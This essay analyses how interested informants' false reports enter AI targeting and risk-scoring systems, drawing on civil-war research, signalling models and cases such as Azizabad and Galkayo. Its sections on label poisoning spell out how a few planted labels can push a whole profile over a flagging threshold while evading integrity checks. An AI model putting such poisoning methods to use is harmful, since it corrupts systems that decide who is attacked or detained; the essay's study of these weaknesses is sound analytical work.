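# Interested Informants and False Labels in AI Targeting and Risk-Scoring Systems

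## How an informant's word becomes a machine's label

Some armies and government agencies use software to help decide whom to attack, detain or investigate. Targeting systems propose or rank people or places for military attack. Other programs give each person a risk score, a number estimating how likely that person is to do harm or to belong to a suspect class, such as insurgents or benefit cheats. All of this software uses data about people, and some of that data starts as something one person told an official about another.

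An informant is anyone outside the deciding body who tells it something about another person or place, such as a paid agent in a village or a neighbour who calls a child-abuse hotline. An interested informant gains or loses by what the body decides about the person reported. That stake may be money, leniency in a criminal case, revenge or the removal of a rival. Many interested informants tell the truth, but their stake gives them a reason to make a report whether or not it is true.

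In a hypothetical case, a woman sells fuel in a border town occupied by a foreign army, and a man two streets away has started selling it for less. She falsely tells an army intelligence officer that he is an insurgent who carries money for an armed group. The army runs a targeting system that she has never heard of.

### How a model learns from labelled cases

The core of such a system is usually a model, a rule that turns facts about a person into a guess. To build it, engineers collect past cases, each with features and a label. The features are recorded facts, such as how often a man crosses the border, how many phones he carries and whom he calls. The label is the answer attached to the case, such as "insurgent" or "not an insurgent". A training program, rather than a person, then adjusts the rule until its guesses match the labels as closely as possible. This is called supervised learning.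 *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks on AI from the US standards agency NIST, notes in its definition of the term that humans often supply the labels.

Once the model exists, officials can feed it a new person's features and get a score. The textbook chapter *Classification* compares the ideal score to a lookup table that gives, for each combination of features, the fraction of people with those features who belong to the class. In symbols, $r(x) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$, where $x$ is the person's features and $Y=1$ means that the person belongs to the class.

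Suppose the army's training data contain 20 men who cross the border every week, carry two phones and handle a lot of cash, and 2 of the 20 are labeled "insurgent". A new man with the same habits gets a score of 2/20, or 0.10. The army picks a threshold, say 0.25, and flags everyone who scores above it. A flagged man who is not an insurgent is a false positive, and an insurgent whom the system misses is a false negative. The best threshold depends on which mistake is worse. If the two are equally bad, it is one half. It rises as false positives become worse, and an army that is more worried about missing an insurgent will set it lower.

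Real data never contain 20 people for every combination of features, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Models therefore fill the gaps from similar cases. This makes them useful, but it also means a label attached to one man can change the scores of people who merely resemble him.

Insurgents are rare, too. If 50 of a district's 10,000 adults belong to the armed group, the base rate (the share of the population that truly belongs to the class sought) is 0.5%. A program that flagged nobody would be right 99.5% of the time but would find no insurgents. The model needs examples of insurgents to learn to recognize them, and the army won't have many. If five false examples were added to 50 true ones, they would make up about a tenth of the model's examples of insurgents.

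The training data do not show who is really an insurgent. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the outcome officials care about, $Y^*$, which no database holds, from the recorded proxy, $Y$, which is all that training can use. The gap also matters in testing, because engineers usually judge a model by comparing its predictions with labels they held back from training. If some of those labels also came from the trader's word, flagging her competitor will count as a correct prediction.

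### Four routes for one false report

The trader's report can get into this machinery by four different routes, and the harm differs from one to the next.

The officer may record the competitor as a known insurgent, and engineers may later include that record among the training cases, which turns the trader's report into a training label. This is label poisoning in the strict sense, which means deliberately supplying false labels so that a model trained on them gives the answers the supplier wants. The trader fits this definition a little awkwardly because she has no model in mind. She wants the army to treat one man as an insurgent and doesn't care whether an officer or a program reaches that conclusion. Her label still affects training in the same way as the same label planted by a saboteur.

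In the numbers above, her report adds one man and one "insurgent" to the group, so the score for that profile rises from 2/20 to 3/21, or 0.14, which is still below the threshold. If her brother and a few friends then name four more fuel sellers with the same habits, the score becomes 7/25, or 0.28, and the system flags everyone with the profile, including men whom nobody mentioned. Everything else in the competitor's record is true. He does cross the border every week and carry two phones, so an analyst who double-checked the border logs would find nothing wrong with them. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) defines label flipping, the basic form of the attack, as changing the label while leaving the underlying data alone.

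Computer scientists have a formal version of this problem. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) considers an attacker who changes some of the labels in a clean dataset so that the model the victim trains on it will give the attacker's desired answer for one chosen case, which is not in the training data. The competitor is in the training data, so the chosen case more closely resembles someone who takes over his stall next year and keeps the same suppliers and weekly trips.

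Reports do serve as labels outside war. One part of a child-welfare score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, was trained to predict whether someone would report a child to the hotline again after staff had decided not to investigate. The county dropped that part in 2018. One reason, according to Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, was that high scores could reflect "children embroiled in custody disputes". They do not claim that those calls were false, but a parent in a custody dispute has a strong personal interest in what a report leads to.

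An officer can also enter a report as an input to a model that has already been trained, recording the tip as one more fact about the competitor ("named by a source: yes"). This is not label poisoning, because the rule the model learnt does not change and nobody else's score moves. It is probably worse for the competitor, though. His score changes the same day, and one report may be enough to flag him if the model gives heavy weight to being named. A training label would have no effect until engineers next retrained the model, and even then one label among thousands might do little.

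The size of that weight depends on the training labels. If most of the people labelled "insurgent" got the label because an informant named them, then "named by a source" will predict the label almost perfectly, since both came from the same conversation, and the model will learn to give that feature a large weight. False reports that became labels can therefore increase the effect of later reports used as inputs, even if the later informants have no connection to the earlier ones.

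Or the report may only be the reason anyone looks at the competitor. The officer doesn't believe it yet but opens a file, analysts start to log the competitor's calls, and a drone follows his truck. This could in principle clear him, but in practice his record fills up with contacts, trips and sums of money, some of which will look odd, while the trader's record stays empty because nobody is watching her. This isn't label poisoning either, because the report isn't used to label the case.

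The informant's word does decide who ends up in the data. Guerdan and colleagues list this among the standard problems with labels and call it "selective labels", because officials learn the outcome only for the choice they made. The developers of Allegheny County's second model started with 82,211 records of reported children and built the model from the 45,801 in which staff had opened an in-person investigation. In the border town, this selection could do harm even if every label were correct. Suppose insurgents come from two clans and informants, for reasons of their own, report members of only one. The army investigates those people carefully and labels each one correctly. The model will still learn that membership of that clan is a sign of insurgency, and it will tend to miss the insurgents in the other.

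The last way an informant's word becomes a label is through confirmation after the army has acted. Once soldiers have detained the competitor, or a strike has killed him, an officer has to record who he was. He asks the market contact who gave the original tip, she confirms that he was the man, and the officer enters him as a "confirmed insurgent". At first the entry only records an outcome for reports to headquarters. But *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), takes for granted that developers keep retraining a system on data from its own operation. If the army does that, the confirmation becomes a training label. It looks like the army's own finding, although it rests on the same woman's word as the tip, so anyone who counts entries will mistake one piece of evidence for two.

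An agency can produce this effect without asking the informant anything, if it treats its own action as proof. Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2017), in *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, worried about this problem when they designed the first Allegheny model. The county had investigated half the children in their data, and officials' actions partly determined what happened to those children afterwards. A model trained carelessly on these outcomes would learn to reproduce the staff's past decisions.

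A single lie can take all four routes in turn. The trader's report opens the file, serves as an input, and helps push the competitor over the threshold. Her second conversation with the officer then supplies the label for the next version of the model. A defence that protects only the training data would act only at this last step, after the competitor had been killed or detained.

### Honest error, intruders and people who game their own scores

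Informants also make honest mistakes. They confuse two men with the same name, or mistake a smuggler for a courier. Researchers have written a lot about such "noisy labels", and *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) distinguishes them from label poisoning by intent, since a poisoner picks the false labels that will do the most damage. The trader falls between the two. She lies on purpose, but she isn't choosing her lie to damage a model and wouldn't know how. Results about the most damage a skilled attacker could do with a given number of labels will therefore tend to overstate what she can do with the same number.

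An interested informant's errors follow the informant's stake, which distinguishes them from honest errors better than clustering does. Clustering is some evidence of interest, since five careless labels among 10,000 people would almost never all land on fuel sellers, and five malicious ones easily might. But honest errors can cluster too. An officer who sincerely thinks that anyone driving at night is an insurgent will repeatedly mislabel night drivers. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, call this systematic bias, meaning that the people who assign the labels give the positive one more or less often than the truth warrants. If the competitor raised his prices or left town, the trader would lose her reason to lie about him, but the officer's prejudice would remain.

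Unlike the trader, an intruder breaks into the army's computers or bribes a clerk in order to change correct records. To guard against intruders, Vassilev and colleagues list access controls on the training data and cryptographic or similar checks that the data have not changed since collection. Neither protects against the trader. She doesn't need a password, because the officer's job is to collect what people like her have to say. He writes down her words accurately and the database stores them unchanged, so an integrity check will correctly find no tampering.

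The trader also doesn't need to know anything about the model. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes a close parallel in computer security, where an attacker wants malware detectors to make a particular mistake. Many such detectors learn from labels that antivirus programs assign to files, and anyone may submit files to those labelling services. The attacker submits altered files through the ordinary public channel and waits for developers to collect them with their labels, without knowing the design of the developers' detectors, their training data or their methods. The attacker still has to do some technical work to find a file that the antivirus program labels wrongly. The trader doesn't, because she chooses the label herself if the officer believes her.

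That makes her an odd fit for the research on poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues observe that an attacker who controls the labels can easily make a model err on a chosen target by inserting several mislabeled cases for it to learn from. They explain that researchers therefore mostly study attackers who do not control the labels, which is a harder and more interesting problem. That choice makes sense for computer scientists, but it means that much of the work on targeted attacks assumes the attacker lacks the one power an informant has, control over the labels.

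Finally, some people game their own scores. Xie and Zhang study people who know something about how a model makes decisions and change their own features to get a better result, as when college applicants shape their applications around what the college rewarded the year before. In their model, each person weighs the benefit of a favourable decision against the cost of the change. An actual insurgent in the border town might do the same and leave the second phone at home to get a lower risk score, but would need some idea of what the system looks for. The trader alters someone else's data to raise that person's score, and needs only an officer who will listen.

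Xie and Zhang allow that a student who works harder to get in may really become better qualified, in which case the model's more favourable answer is correct. But nothing about the competitor changes when the trader speaks to the officer. If the competitor knew about the system, he could game it himself with fewer trips, one phone and less cash, but he can't undo a report he doesn't know exists.

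## Why informants misreport, and how far a report can be believed

The fuel trader lied to get rid of a competitor. Other informants lie or keep quiet for other reasons, and the reason affects whether the army puts an innocent person on a suspect list or leaves a guilty one off it.

### What informants stand to gain

When payment distorts informants' reports, it mostly adds innocent people. If an officer pays for each name, a source who has run out of insurgents can still earn money by naming someone else. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), a study of why armed groups kill the civilians they do, Stathis Kalyvas writes that quotas and rewards for "neutralizations" make this worse. An informant on a monthly wage may instead have a reason to hold some names back, because he could lose his job if he gives up a whole cell at once.

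A prisoner who trades names for leniency often knows real insurgents, which makes him more useful than a stranger. A British officer in Malaya recalled that captured fighters gave information to save their lives. *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2012) reviews research by Gonzalo Vargas, which found that paramilitaries in the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja got most of their intelligence from guerrilla defectors. But a prisoner also has friends in the group, and he can protect them while still looking cooperative by naming acquaintances who did nothing. His report then both omits real insurgents and accuses innocent people.

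Revenge leads to many false accusations, but also to some true ones. During the Second World War, a woman in the Norwegian village of Telavaag found out that she hadn't received her share of the coffee and other goods that British agents had brought in. She correctly told the Germans that agents were using the village, and they burned it down and deported all its men. Kalyvas calls a denunciation malicious when the motive is mainly personal and political when it is mainly loyalty to a cause, and he notes that malicious denunciations need not be false. Even so, officials have often been suspicious of informants' motives. In 1941 the Gestapo told its offices to have men who denounced their wives state under oath whether they had started or were considering a divorce.

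An informant who wants to get rid of a rival gains little by naming anyone else, so he may not report any of the real insurgents in the district. An American soldier in the Iraqi city of Tal Afar thought that local informers just picked "people who owe them money or something". Informants can also fabricate evidence. In one Guatemalan town, the army's local agents staged fake battles and painted guerrilla slogans on the walls so that the army would think rebels had infiltrated the town and leave the agents free to run an extortion racket.

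People who want to protect their own side stay silent about it, and sometimes they steer the army towards somebody else. An American in Vietnam complained that "no agent ever calls an airstrike on his own village." When informants do both, the army underestimates the threat from their village and overestimates the threat from the neighbouring one.

Finally, some people inform only to avoid harm. Someone under torture may give any name that will make it stop. Threats can also apply to whole communities. Rex Douglass, whose work on the Vietnam War Kalyvas also reviews, argues that a credible threat of random attacks can push civilians into informing. He found that communities that gave more information suffered more targeted violence but less indiscriminate violence. Some of that information was presumably true, but a villager who knows no insurgents faces the same threat as one who does, and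 may have only innocent people to name. *'It's Not Gossip, It's True'*, a study of Guatemalan police files from 1970 to 1985, describes denunciation partly as a strategy for survival and questions how voluntary it was.

Fear of the other side, by contrast, keeps people from reporting what they know. In the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa, most people knew which families were revolutionary, but they told the government nothing because any neighbour might report them to the Vietcong.

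### Denunciation as an exchange

In Kalyvas's theory, an armed group in a war without front lines doesn't know who its enemy's fighters and helpers are, because they hide among civilians. To deter people from helping the enemy, the group has to punish helpers individually. If it kills at random, staying out of trouble is no safer than helping the enemy, and people turn to the enemy for protection. Local people know who has done what, so they give the group names, and in exchange the group carries out violence for them.

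Kalyvas thinks that most people dislike killing with their own hands, and that a civil war lets them have a personal enemy killed without doing it themselves. The sociologist Jan Gross had a similar idea about totalitarian states. According to *A Little Swine*, an essay in the London Review of Books, he saw denunciation as "privatisation" because it let individuals use the state's coercive power to settle private grievances.

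Evidence of malicious denunciation is plentiful, but most of it consists of memoirs, interviews and soldiers' remarks. An American officer in Iraq said that one out of a hundred tips from Iraqi intelligence had worked out. In 2003 the Colombian government arrested 74 people in the small town of Cartagena del Chairá on the word of one man, whom many locals accused of malice.

Archives provide firmer evidence. The historian Peter Hart compared the IRA's killings of supposed informers in 1916–23 with British intelligence records. Although the IRA was operating among people it knew well, very few of the people it killed as informers had informed, and it never suspected or punished the great majority of those who had.

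This evidence doesn't show how often informants misreport, and Kalyvas thinks it is impossible to estimate the proportion of false positives and false negatives. In his fieldwork in Greece, he found no one who openly admitted to denouncing anyone, although several people admitted to acts of violence. The cases that reach historians are also likely to be those in which somebody discovered or at least suspected the lie.

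Armed groups generally know that many denunciations are false, but Kalyvas found very few instances of effective cross-checking in civil wars, especially in contested areas. Groups more often look for visible features that seem to fit the accusation. The Vietcong, for example, were suspicious of people who travelled to market towns where the government was present. In one Greek village the rebels killed the mayor, probably after a malicious denunciation by the brother of a woman whom the mayor had falsely promised to marry. The mayor also met the occupation authorities often, as mayors did, and Kalyvas suspects that these meetings were decisive. The fuel trader's competitor has the same problem, because his accurate record of border trips seems to fit the false report against him.

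Groups can also make more mistakes than one might expect and still deter collaboration. Killings deter people who believe that the group chooses its victims with some care, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a dead man was secretly helping the enemy. An Algerian remembered being surprised at who turned out to be a traitor, and then reasoning that "they must have been, since the FLN executed them". (The FLN was the movement fighting for independence from France.) Kalyvas makes the same point about the Phoenix program in Vietnam, which observers described as both inaccurate and effective. An army could therefore be satisfied with a campaign even if its records were far too inaccurate to use as training labels.

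### When a false report pays

Motives are plentiful almost everywhere, so Kalyvas puts more weight on what holds people back. In its simplest form, a false report pays when

$$pB > qC,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the army acts on the report, $B$ is what the informant gains if it does, $q$ is the chance of exposure and $C$ is the penalty.

Suppose the trader would earn an extra $2,000 with her competitor gone. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the army will act and a 2% chance that it will catch her lying, which would cost her $10,000. The lie has an expected gain of $600 and an expected cost of $200, so it pays. If the officers became more sceptical and acted on half as many reports, her expected gain would fall to $300, still more than the expected cost. If they kept acting on reports at the original rate, they would have to raise the chance of catching her above 6% to deter her.

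The condition assumes that nothing happens to an informant who stays silent. That is true of the trader but not of a man whose interrogator threatens him with prison. If he can avoid a penalty $S$ by talking, he will talk when $pB + S > qC$. He may give a false name even if he gains nothing from what happens to the person he names.

Kalyvas's own model has the same structure, but the danger comes from the victim's family, who may denounce the informant to the rival army. The informant's expected utility is $p(x - qy)$, where $x$ is his satisfaction at having a local enemy killed, $y$ is the loss from his own death, and $q$ is now the chance that the family retaliates after a killing. Because $p$ multiplies both terms, it doesn't affect the decision, and he should denounce whenever $x > qy$. In a simulation Kalyvas sets $x$ at 33 and $y$ at 100, so a villager will denounce an enemy as long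 as the chance of retaliation is below about one in three.

If an informant can suffer only after the army has acted, an officer who acts on fewer reports reduces the gain from lying and the danger in the same proportion, so lying remains just as worthwhile. A penalty for lies that officers catch before acting doesn't have this weakness. Retaliation also falls on truthful informants, so it can deter people from reporting real insurgents as effectively as it deters them from inventing false ones.

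The risk of retaliation depends on who controls the area. Kalyvas divides territory into five zones, from total government control to total rebel control. In the middle zone, where the two sides are equally strong, neither can protect its informants, so he predicts no denunciations even though many people are helping one side or the other. Where one side is dominant but not in full control, informing is fairly safe and there are still real collaborators to inform on, so he expects most of the selective killing there. Under total control, informing is safest, but the enemy has hardly any helpers left, and most accusations will be false.

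Kalyvas tested the theory in the chapter *Empirics II* with village-by-village data from the Argolid, a region of southern Greece. Later work with American military data on Vietnamese hamlets gave results consistent with it. Barrancabermeja fits less well, because the paramilitaries there picked out individuals in neighbourhoods that the guerrillas nearly controlled, where the theory predicts that civilians would be too frightened to talk. Vargas attributes this to defectors, who gave the paramilitaries information instead.

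If the theory is roughly right, fear is another source of selective labels, and a model trained on such labels could easily mislabel a district as peaceful when people there are afraid to talk.

### What one report is worth

Even a fairly good informant will be wrong about most of the people he names if members of the group are rare enough. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 adults in a district belong to the armed group, and an informant names half of the members and 1% of everyone else. He names 50 members and 99 nonmembers, so a person he names has about a 34% chance of being a member. The other 50 members are among the 9,851 people he didn't name.

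The same calculation is easier to extend in odds. Write $M$ for "is a member" and $R$ for "the driver names him":

$$\frac{P(M \mid R)}{P(\text{not } M \mid R)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(R \mid M)}{P(R \mid \text{not } M)} = \frac{1}{99} \times \frac{0.50}{0.01} \approx 0.51.$$

The last ratio, 50, measures how strongly the report should move the officer's belief. It is large, but the odds started at 1 to 99, so the report is still more likely to be wrong than right. In the border town, where the base rate was 0.5%, the same driver would be right only about 20% of the time. Where the enemy has almost no helpers, he would nearly always be wrong.

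A second source can make an accusation much more reliable. If a schoolteacher is as accurate as the driver and makes her mistakes independently, she will name 25 of the 50 members he correctly named, but only about one of the 99 innocent people he named. Someone named by both has about a 96% chance of being a member. British officers in Kenya relied on this idea when they used several hooded informers at once, expecting two or three of them to recognize any real insurgent.

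All of the improvement comes from the independence of the errors. If the teacher is repeating what the driver told her, she will name everyone he named, innocent or not, and the figure stays at 34%. A shared motive can have the same effect even if they never discuss it. Suppose both have a grudge against the same clan, and she names half of the innocent people he named and half of the members. That leaves 25 members and about 50 innocent people, which is 34% again.

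Agreement can even count against an accusation. If the fuel trader's brother backs every lie she tells but confirms only half of her true reports, his support should halve the odds that the person she named is an insurgent.

The accused person's record may not be independent of the report. Kalyvas observes that the people most likely to suffer are those who have personal enemies and also fit the public profile of disloyalty. If a liar chooses a victim who already looks suspicious because the lie is more likely to work, then a match between the report and the profile is weaker evidence that the report is true than it seems.

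An informant's average accuracy can hide how unreliable he is about a particular person. The bus driver might be honest about nearly everyone but have one enemy whom he would name whether or not the man was an insurgent. For that man the likelihood ratio is 1 instead of 50, so the officer's estimate that he is an insurgent should stay at 1% after the report.

The same reasoning applies to the American officer's remark that one Iraqi tip in a hundred worked out. If insurgents made up 1% of the people the informants might have named, the tips would have been no more accurate than names picked at random from that group. Nobody knows the true base rate, though, and the officer was speaking loosely.

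### What an interested adviser can convey

Informants choose what to say, and officers who know this can adjust for it, so a source's accuracy is not the fixed number assumed so far. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information an adviser with a known interest conveys to someone who will act on the advice. Their adviser knows the truth, can say anything without penalty, and cares about what the other person does.

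Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, set out a simple version of the problem. The truth $\theta$ is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here $\theta$ could be how dangerous a man is. The officer wants his response $y$ to equal $\theta$, and the informant wants it to equal $\theta + b$, where $b$ is her bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual response and the one they want.

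If the officer took her numbers literally, she would add $b$ to each one. He would expect this and subtract $b$, so she would add more, until he could learn nothing from the numbers. She can credibly report only rough categories. Suppose $b$ is 0.1 and she can say "minor" or "serious". The two words can be credible if "minor" covers everything from 0 to 0.3 and "serious" covers the rest. The officer then responds at the middle of each range, at 0.15 or 0.65. When the truth is exactly 0.3, she wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both. She prefers the milder response when the truth is below 0.3 and the harsher one when it is above, so she has no reason to lie about the category.

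In general the dividing line falls at $\tfrac{1}{2} - 2b$. As her bias grows, "minor" covers a smaller range, until at $b = \tfrac{1}{4}$ it covers nothing and her advice is worthless. Crawford and Sobel show more broadly that the informant in effect reveals only which interval the truth lies in, and that she can convey more when the two people's interests are closer. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel* (2021) identifies incorrect statements in the proof of a central theorem and repairs the proof; the theorem itself was correct.

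The informant in this model has a reason to be honest because she doesn't want the officer to overreact. She would like a minor smuggler to get a slightly harsher punishment than he deserves, but not an airstrike. Someone reporting a nuisance in her own street may well feel the same way, but the fuel trader wants her competitor gone whether or not he is dangerous. She would therefore never choose the milder word, and an officer who understood this would ignore her completely.

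Crawford and Sobel's model assumes that the person receiving advice knows exactly how biased the adviser is, but an officer usually doesn't know this about an informant. A woman he meets at a market may be brave, frightened or greedy. If he trusts her because other informants have been honest, she can exploit that trust, but if he trusts nobody, he loses the honest reports too.

People may be somewhat more honest than the theory implies. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* describes laboratory experiments in which advisers conveyed less information when interests diverged, as Crawford and Sobel predicted, but consistently more than their theory implied. That is some reason not to treat every interested informant as worthless, though it is weaker evidence about someone who could get rid of a competitor with one conversation.

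### When opposed interests bring out the truth

Courts deal with interested parties partly by hearing both sides. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when such competition brings out all the relevant information. The parties in their analysis provide verifiable information. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that people in models of this kind can withhold what they know but cannot lie about it.

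Under that assumption, a shrewd officer might not need competing reports. Suppose the competitor gets a customs slip for each border crossing and can't forge one. The officer asks for all the slips and assumes the worst about any that are missing. The competitor then has every reason to hand over each slip that looks better than the worst case, so the officer learns everything without hearing from the trader. This works only if the officer knows that the slips exist and what the competitor wants him to believe.

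Milgrom and Roberts found that competition isn't generally sufficient either if the officer is naive or poorly informed, since several parties may want to hide the same fact. It can help if their interests are sufficiently opposed. If a slip clears the competitor, he will want to produce it, and if it incriminates him, the trader will, because it helps his case.

This is encouraging for disputes about documents, but an accusation like "he carries money for the insurgents" rarely comes with a document, such as a customs slip, that could be checked. The trader can easily make up the accusation, and the competitor can hardly prove that he has never carried the money. Vaccari (2023) argues more generally that a decision maker can rely on opposed, well-informed parties when misreporting is prohibitively expensive, but that in many situations people can misreport at a reasonable cost.

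Krishna and Morgan studied the harder case of two advisers who know the truth but cannot prove it, and who each know the other is being consulted. If both are biased in the same direction, the officer learns no more than he would from the less biased one alone. If they are biased in opposite directions, he gains by hearing both unless both are extremists, in which case he learns nothing. The published version, *A Model of Expertise* (2001), adds that when the biases are opposed, a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal may reveal the whole truth.

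The trader's brother is therefore no help, which agrees with the arithmetic above. The competitor's mother may not be much help either. She will say the competitor is innocent and the trader will say he is guilty, whatever he has done, so the officer could have predicted both statements. A customer who mildly prefers the competitor's prices would be a better witness, but he often won't know anything, because people who help insurgents try to keep it secret. None of these results applies unless the officer hears from the other side.

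Evidence can be useful even if it can be faked. In *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, Sanchirico models courts and regulators that set a person's fine according to the evidence he presents, which costs him more or less to produce depending on how he behaved. Sanchirico argues that evidence nobody could falsify is unlikely to be the best choice even when it is available.

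Something similar could apply to accusations. An informant who knows where an insurgent hides his rifles can easily lead soldiers to them, while a liar would have to buy rifles and bury them. Having to do this would probably deter the fuel trader. It might not have deterred the Guatemalan agents, who had a whole town to extort and were already staging battles.

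## Strikes, detentions and suspect lists built on false reports

Real cases are less clear than the fuel trader's. Outsiders seldom learn who the informant was, and almost everyone involved has a reason to slant their account. In four cases, enough is public to trace reports from the people who made them to what officials did next: a raid on an Afghan village, an American air strike in Somalia, the risk assessments at the Guantánamo Bay prison, and a computer file of suspects from the Vietnam War. As far as anyone has reported, people rather than trained models made the decisions in all four. But each case produced official records that labelled people as enemies, and a model would learn from records like these.

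### Azizabad

In 2007 the security company ArmorGroup needed about 30 local guards for an American-funded construction project at Shindand airbase in western Afghanistan. According to a 2010 report by the U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee, it got half of them from each of two local warlords, whom its staff called Mr. White and Mr. Pink. That December, village elders arranged a truce in a gun battle between the two men's followers. As the warlords walked towards each other, Pink shot White, who died soon afterwards. ArmorGroup's team leader at the base thought Pink wanted all the airfield work for himself, but White's brother took over the family business. By the summer of 2008 a sister company of ArmorGroup was paying the brother, whom staff called Mr. White II, about $12,350 a month for guards, cleaners, cooks and vehicles. Pink stood to gain if White II disappeared, and he also had to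 worry about revenge.

On 21 August 2008 two local people visited an American army sergeant, who called them Romeo and Juliet. They told him that Mullah Sadeq, a Taliban commander, would meet other commanders and fighters that night at White II's house in the village of Azizabad. In the afternoon they came back with details of the meeting's security, and that night they phoned to say that Sadeq had arrived.

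When the Americans checked the report, Marines at the base told the sergeant that Sadeq was on the military's target list. One of them emailed another officer, who replied that White II was Sadeq's uncle and that Sadeq wanted his help with some kind of deal, perhaps to make peace with the government. The committee counted this as corroboration, since Romeo and Juliet had earlier reported that White II was planning to buy Sadeq a government post. But the reply confirmed only that the two men were related and had business to discuss, which a local rival would probably also have known and could have used to make a false report convincing. The key claim, that Sadeq and his fighters would be in the house that night, still rested on Romeo and Juliet and whoever had told them. The sergeant had also raised a claim that White II was funding the Taliban, but said that nobody could act on it because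 it came from a single source, whereas the meeting was reported by two sources who had come in together.

American and Afghan soldiers set out that evening and came under fire as they neared the village. A gunship fired in support over the next two hours, and a drone dropped a 500-pound bomb. White II died, along with seven of his men who worked as guards for the ArmorGroup companies.

Official counts of the other deaths differ. According to HeraldNet's *Feud, falsehoods inspired U.S. Afghan attack*, the American military first announced that 30 militants and no civilians had died, then admitted to five civilian deaths. An American general, Michael Callan, later investigated and concluded that 33 civilians and 22 militants had died. Investigators for the Afghan government and the United Nations found that about 90 civilians had died, and President Hamid Karzai's office said none of the dead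 were Taliban.

The disagreement is partly about whether to count the armed men who died as militants. Callan thought that some of them were probably ArmorGroup guards. Guards carry guns and may well shoot at soldiers who approach their village at night, whatever they think of the Taliban. Soldiers who searched the village also found anti-tank mines, thousands of rounds of ammunition and rough sketches of what looked like the airfield. A guard might have a sketch of the place he guards, but the mines are harder to explain. Afghan officials had also seized weapons from White II earlier that summer, although a Marine officer heard that they really did so because he hadn't paid large enough bribes.

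The first Mr. White's real name was Timor Shah, and the Afghanistan Independent Human Rights Commission blamed a former business partner of his. According to Global Issues' *U.S.: Ignorance of Afghan Society Led to Botched Raids*, the commission found that this man still hated the family and had falsely told coalition forces that a large number of Taliban would gather in Azizabad. By this account, the gathering was a memorial ceremony for Timor Shah. Four days after the raid, a manager at ArmorGroup's sister company wrote in an email that people believed the military's source belonged to Pink's militia, and called Pink "pretty shrewd".

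In February 2009 an Afghan court convicted Pink of supplying the false information and sentenced him to death, but the verdict was later overturned. HeraldNet, which gives his name as Mohammed Nader, reported that villagers had testified to seeing him with the raiders. Their testimony, if true, would show that he helped the Americans but not that he lied to them. Callan dismissed the story of a feud as "disingenuous, without merit, and concretely disputed" by his evidence. The U.S. Congress report's evidence connecting the tip to Pink is mostly what company staff and White's family believed.

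The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The committee thought the Taliban meeting was real and apparently coincided with the memorial. A memorial would bring relatives and armed men to the house on a date that many people knew in advance, and one of those relatives was a Taliban commander. Someone who wanted White II dead could have told the Americans the truth or exaggerated the Taliban presence. Although the feud is well documented, it is unclear how much of the report was false. Either way, the Americans' checks would not have caught a lie about who was coming.

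If Pink did plan the raid, he gained little from it. He went to jail, and although ArmorGroup dismissed the guards at the airbase who were loyal to the Whites, its sister company kept the ones it employed. Within a week, a third brother had taken over the sister company's security work, on condition that it hire the dead guards' brothers to replace them.

Other officials in Afghanistan described the same problem. Colonel David Lamm, a former American chief of staff there, recalled that when a tribal leader called a group Taliban, it often turned out to be a competing tribe. Global Issues reports that a provincial governor told the UN investigator Philip Alston that some people in his province took money from anyone with a grudge and passed false tips to the international forces. An officer who asks such an informant what he has against the accused will not uncover the motive, because the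 informant has no grudge of his own and the officer never meets the person who paid him.

### Galkayo

The Somali town of Galkayo is divided between two rival regional states, Puntland and Galmudug. On 28 September 2016, an American air strike near the town killed a group of armed men. The US Africa Command said they were fighters from al-Shabaab, an Islamist group linked to al-Qaeda, who had attacked Somali troops and their American advisers during an operation against bomb-makers. The EastAfrican's *Somalia* (2016) reported both this statement and Galmudug's reply that the strike had killed 13 of its own soldiers and that its rivals had deliberately misled the Americans. Somalia's federal government also feared a false tip from Puntland, according to The Jakarta Post's *Somalia accuses US over airstrike* (2016), while the Pentagon insisted that it had killed nine al-Shabaab fighters. Time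 (2016) and Airwars' *US accused of killing 22 Somali soldiers and civilians* (2016) both attributed a higher toll of 22, which includes civilians as well as soldiers, to Somali officials.

The US military changed its account in November. Arab News' *US airstrike in Somalia killed local militia, not Al-Shabab* (2016) describes a draft statement, obtained by Reuters, in which the military accepted that the dead were members of a local militia. It counted ten killed and three wounded, none of them civilians. A revised statement on 15 November, quoted by Airwars, added that the fighters had attacked a patrol led by the PSF, a Puntland force, and that US forces had struck because the PSF asked them to and because of "their own assessment of the situation".

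A rival force asked for the strike, and the Americans misidentified the people they killed, but it isn't known whether the request caused the mistake. Nobody has published what the Puntland soldiers told the Americans about the men shooting at them. They may have lied, or they may have believed the men were al-Shabaab. robertk.space's *US Strike on Galmudug Soldiers fuels clan tensions between Puntland and Galmudug* (2020) describes possible ties between Galmudug's soldiers and al-Shabaab, which often sided with weaker clans against stronger ones. Galmudug's soldiers often went unpaid and tended to follow their clans rather than their commanders, so a man could easily have been both a government soldier and a friend of al-Shabaab. It's also possible that the patrol only asked for help and an American identified the attackers as al-Shabaab. "Their own assessment" seems to mean the Americans'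 assessment, but people under fire can tell that someone is shooting much more easily than they can tell whose side he is on.

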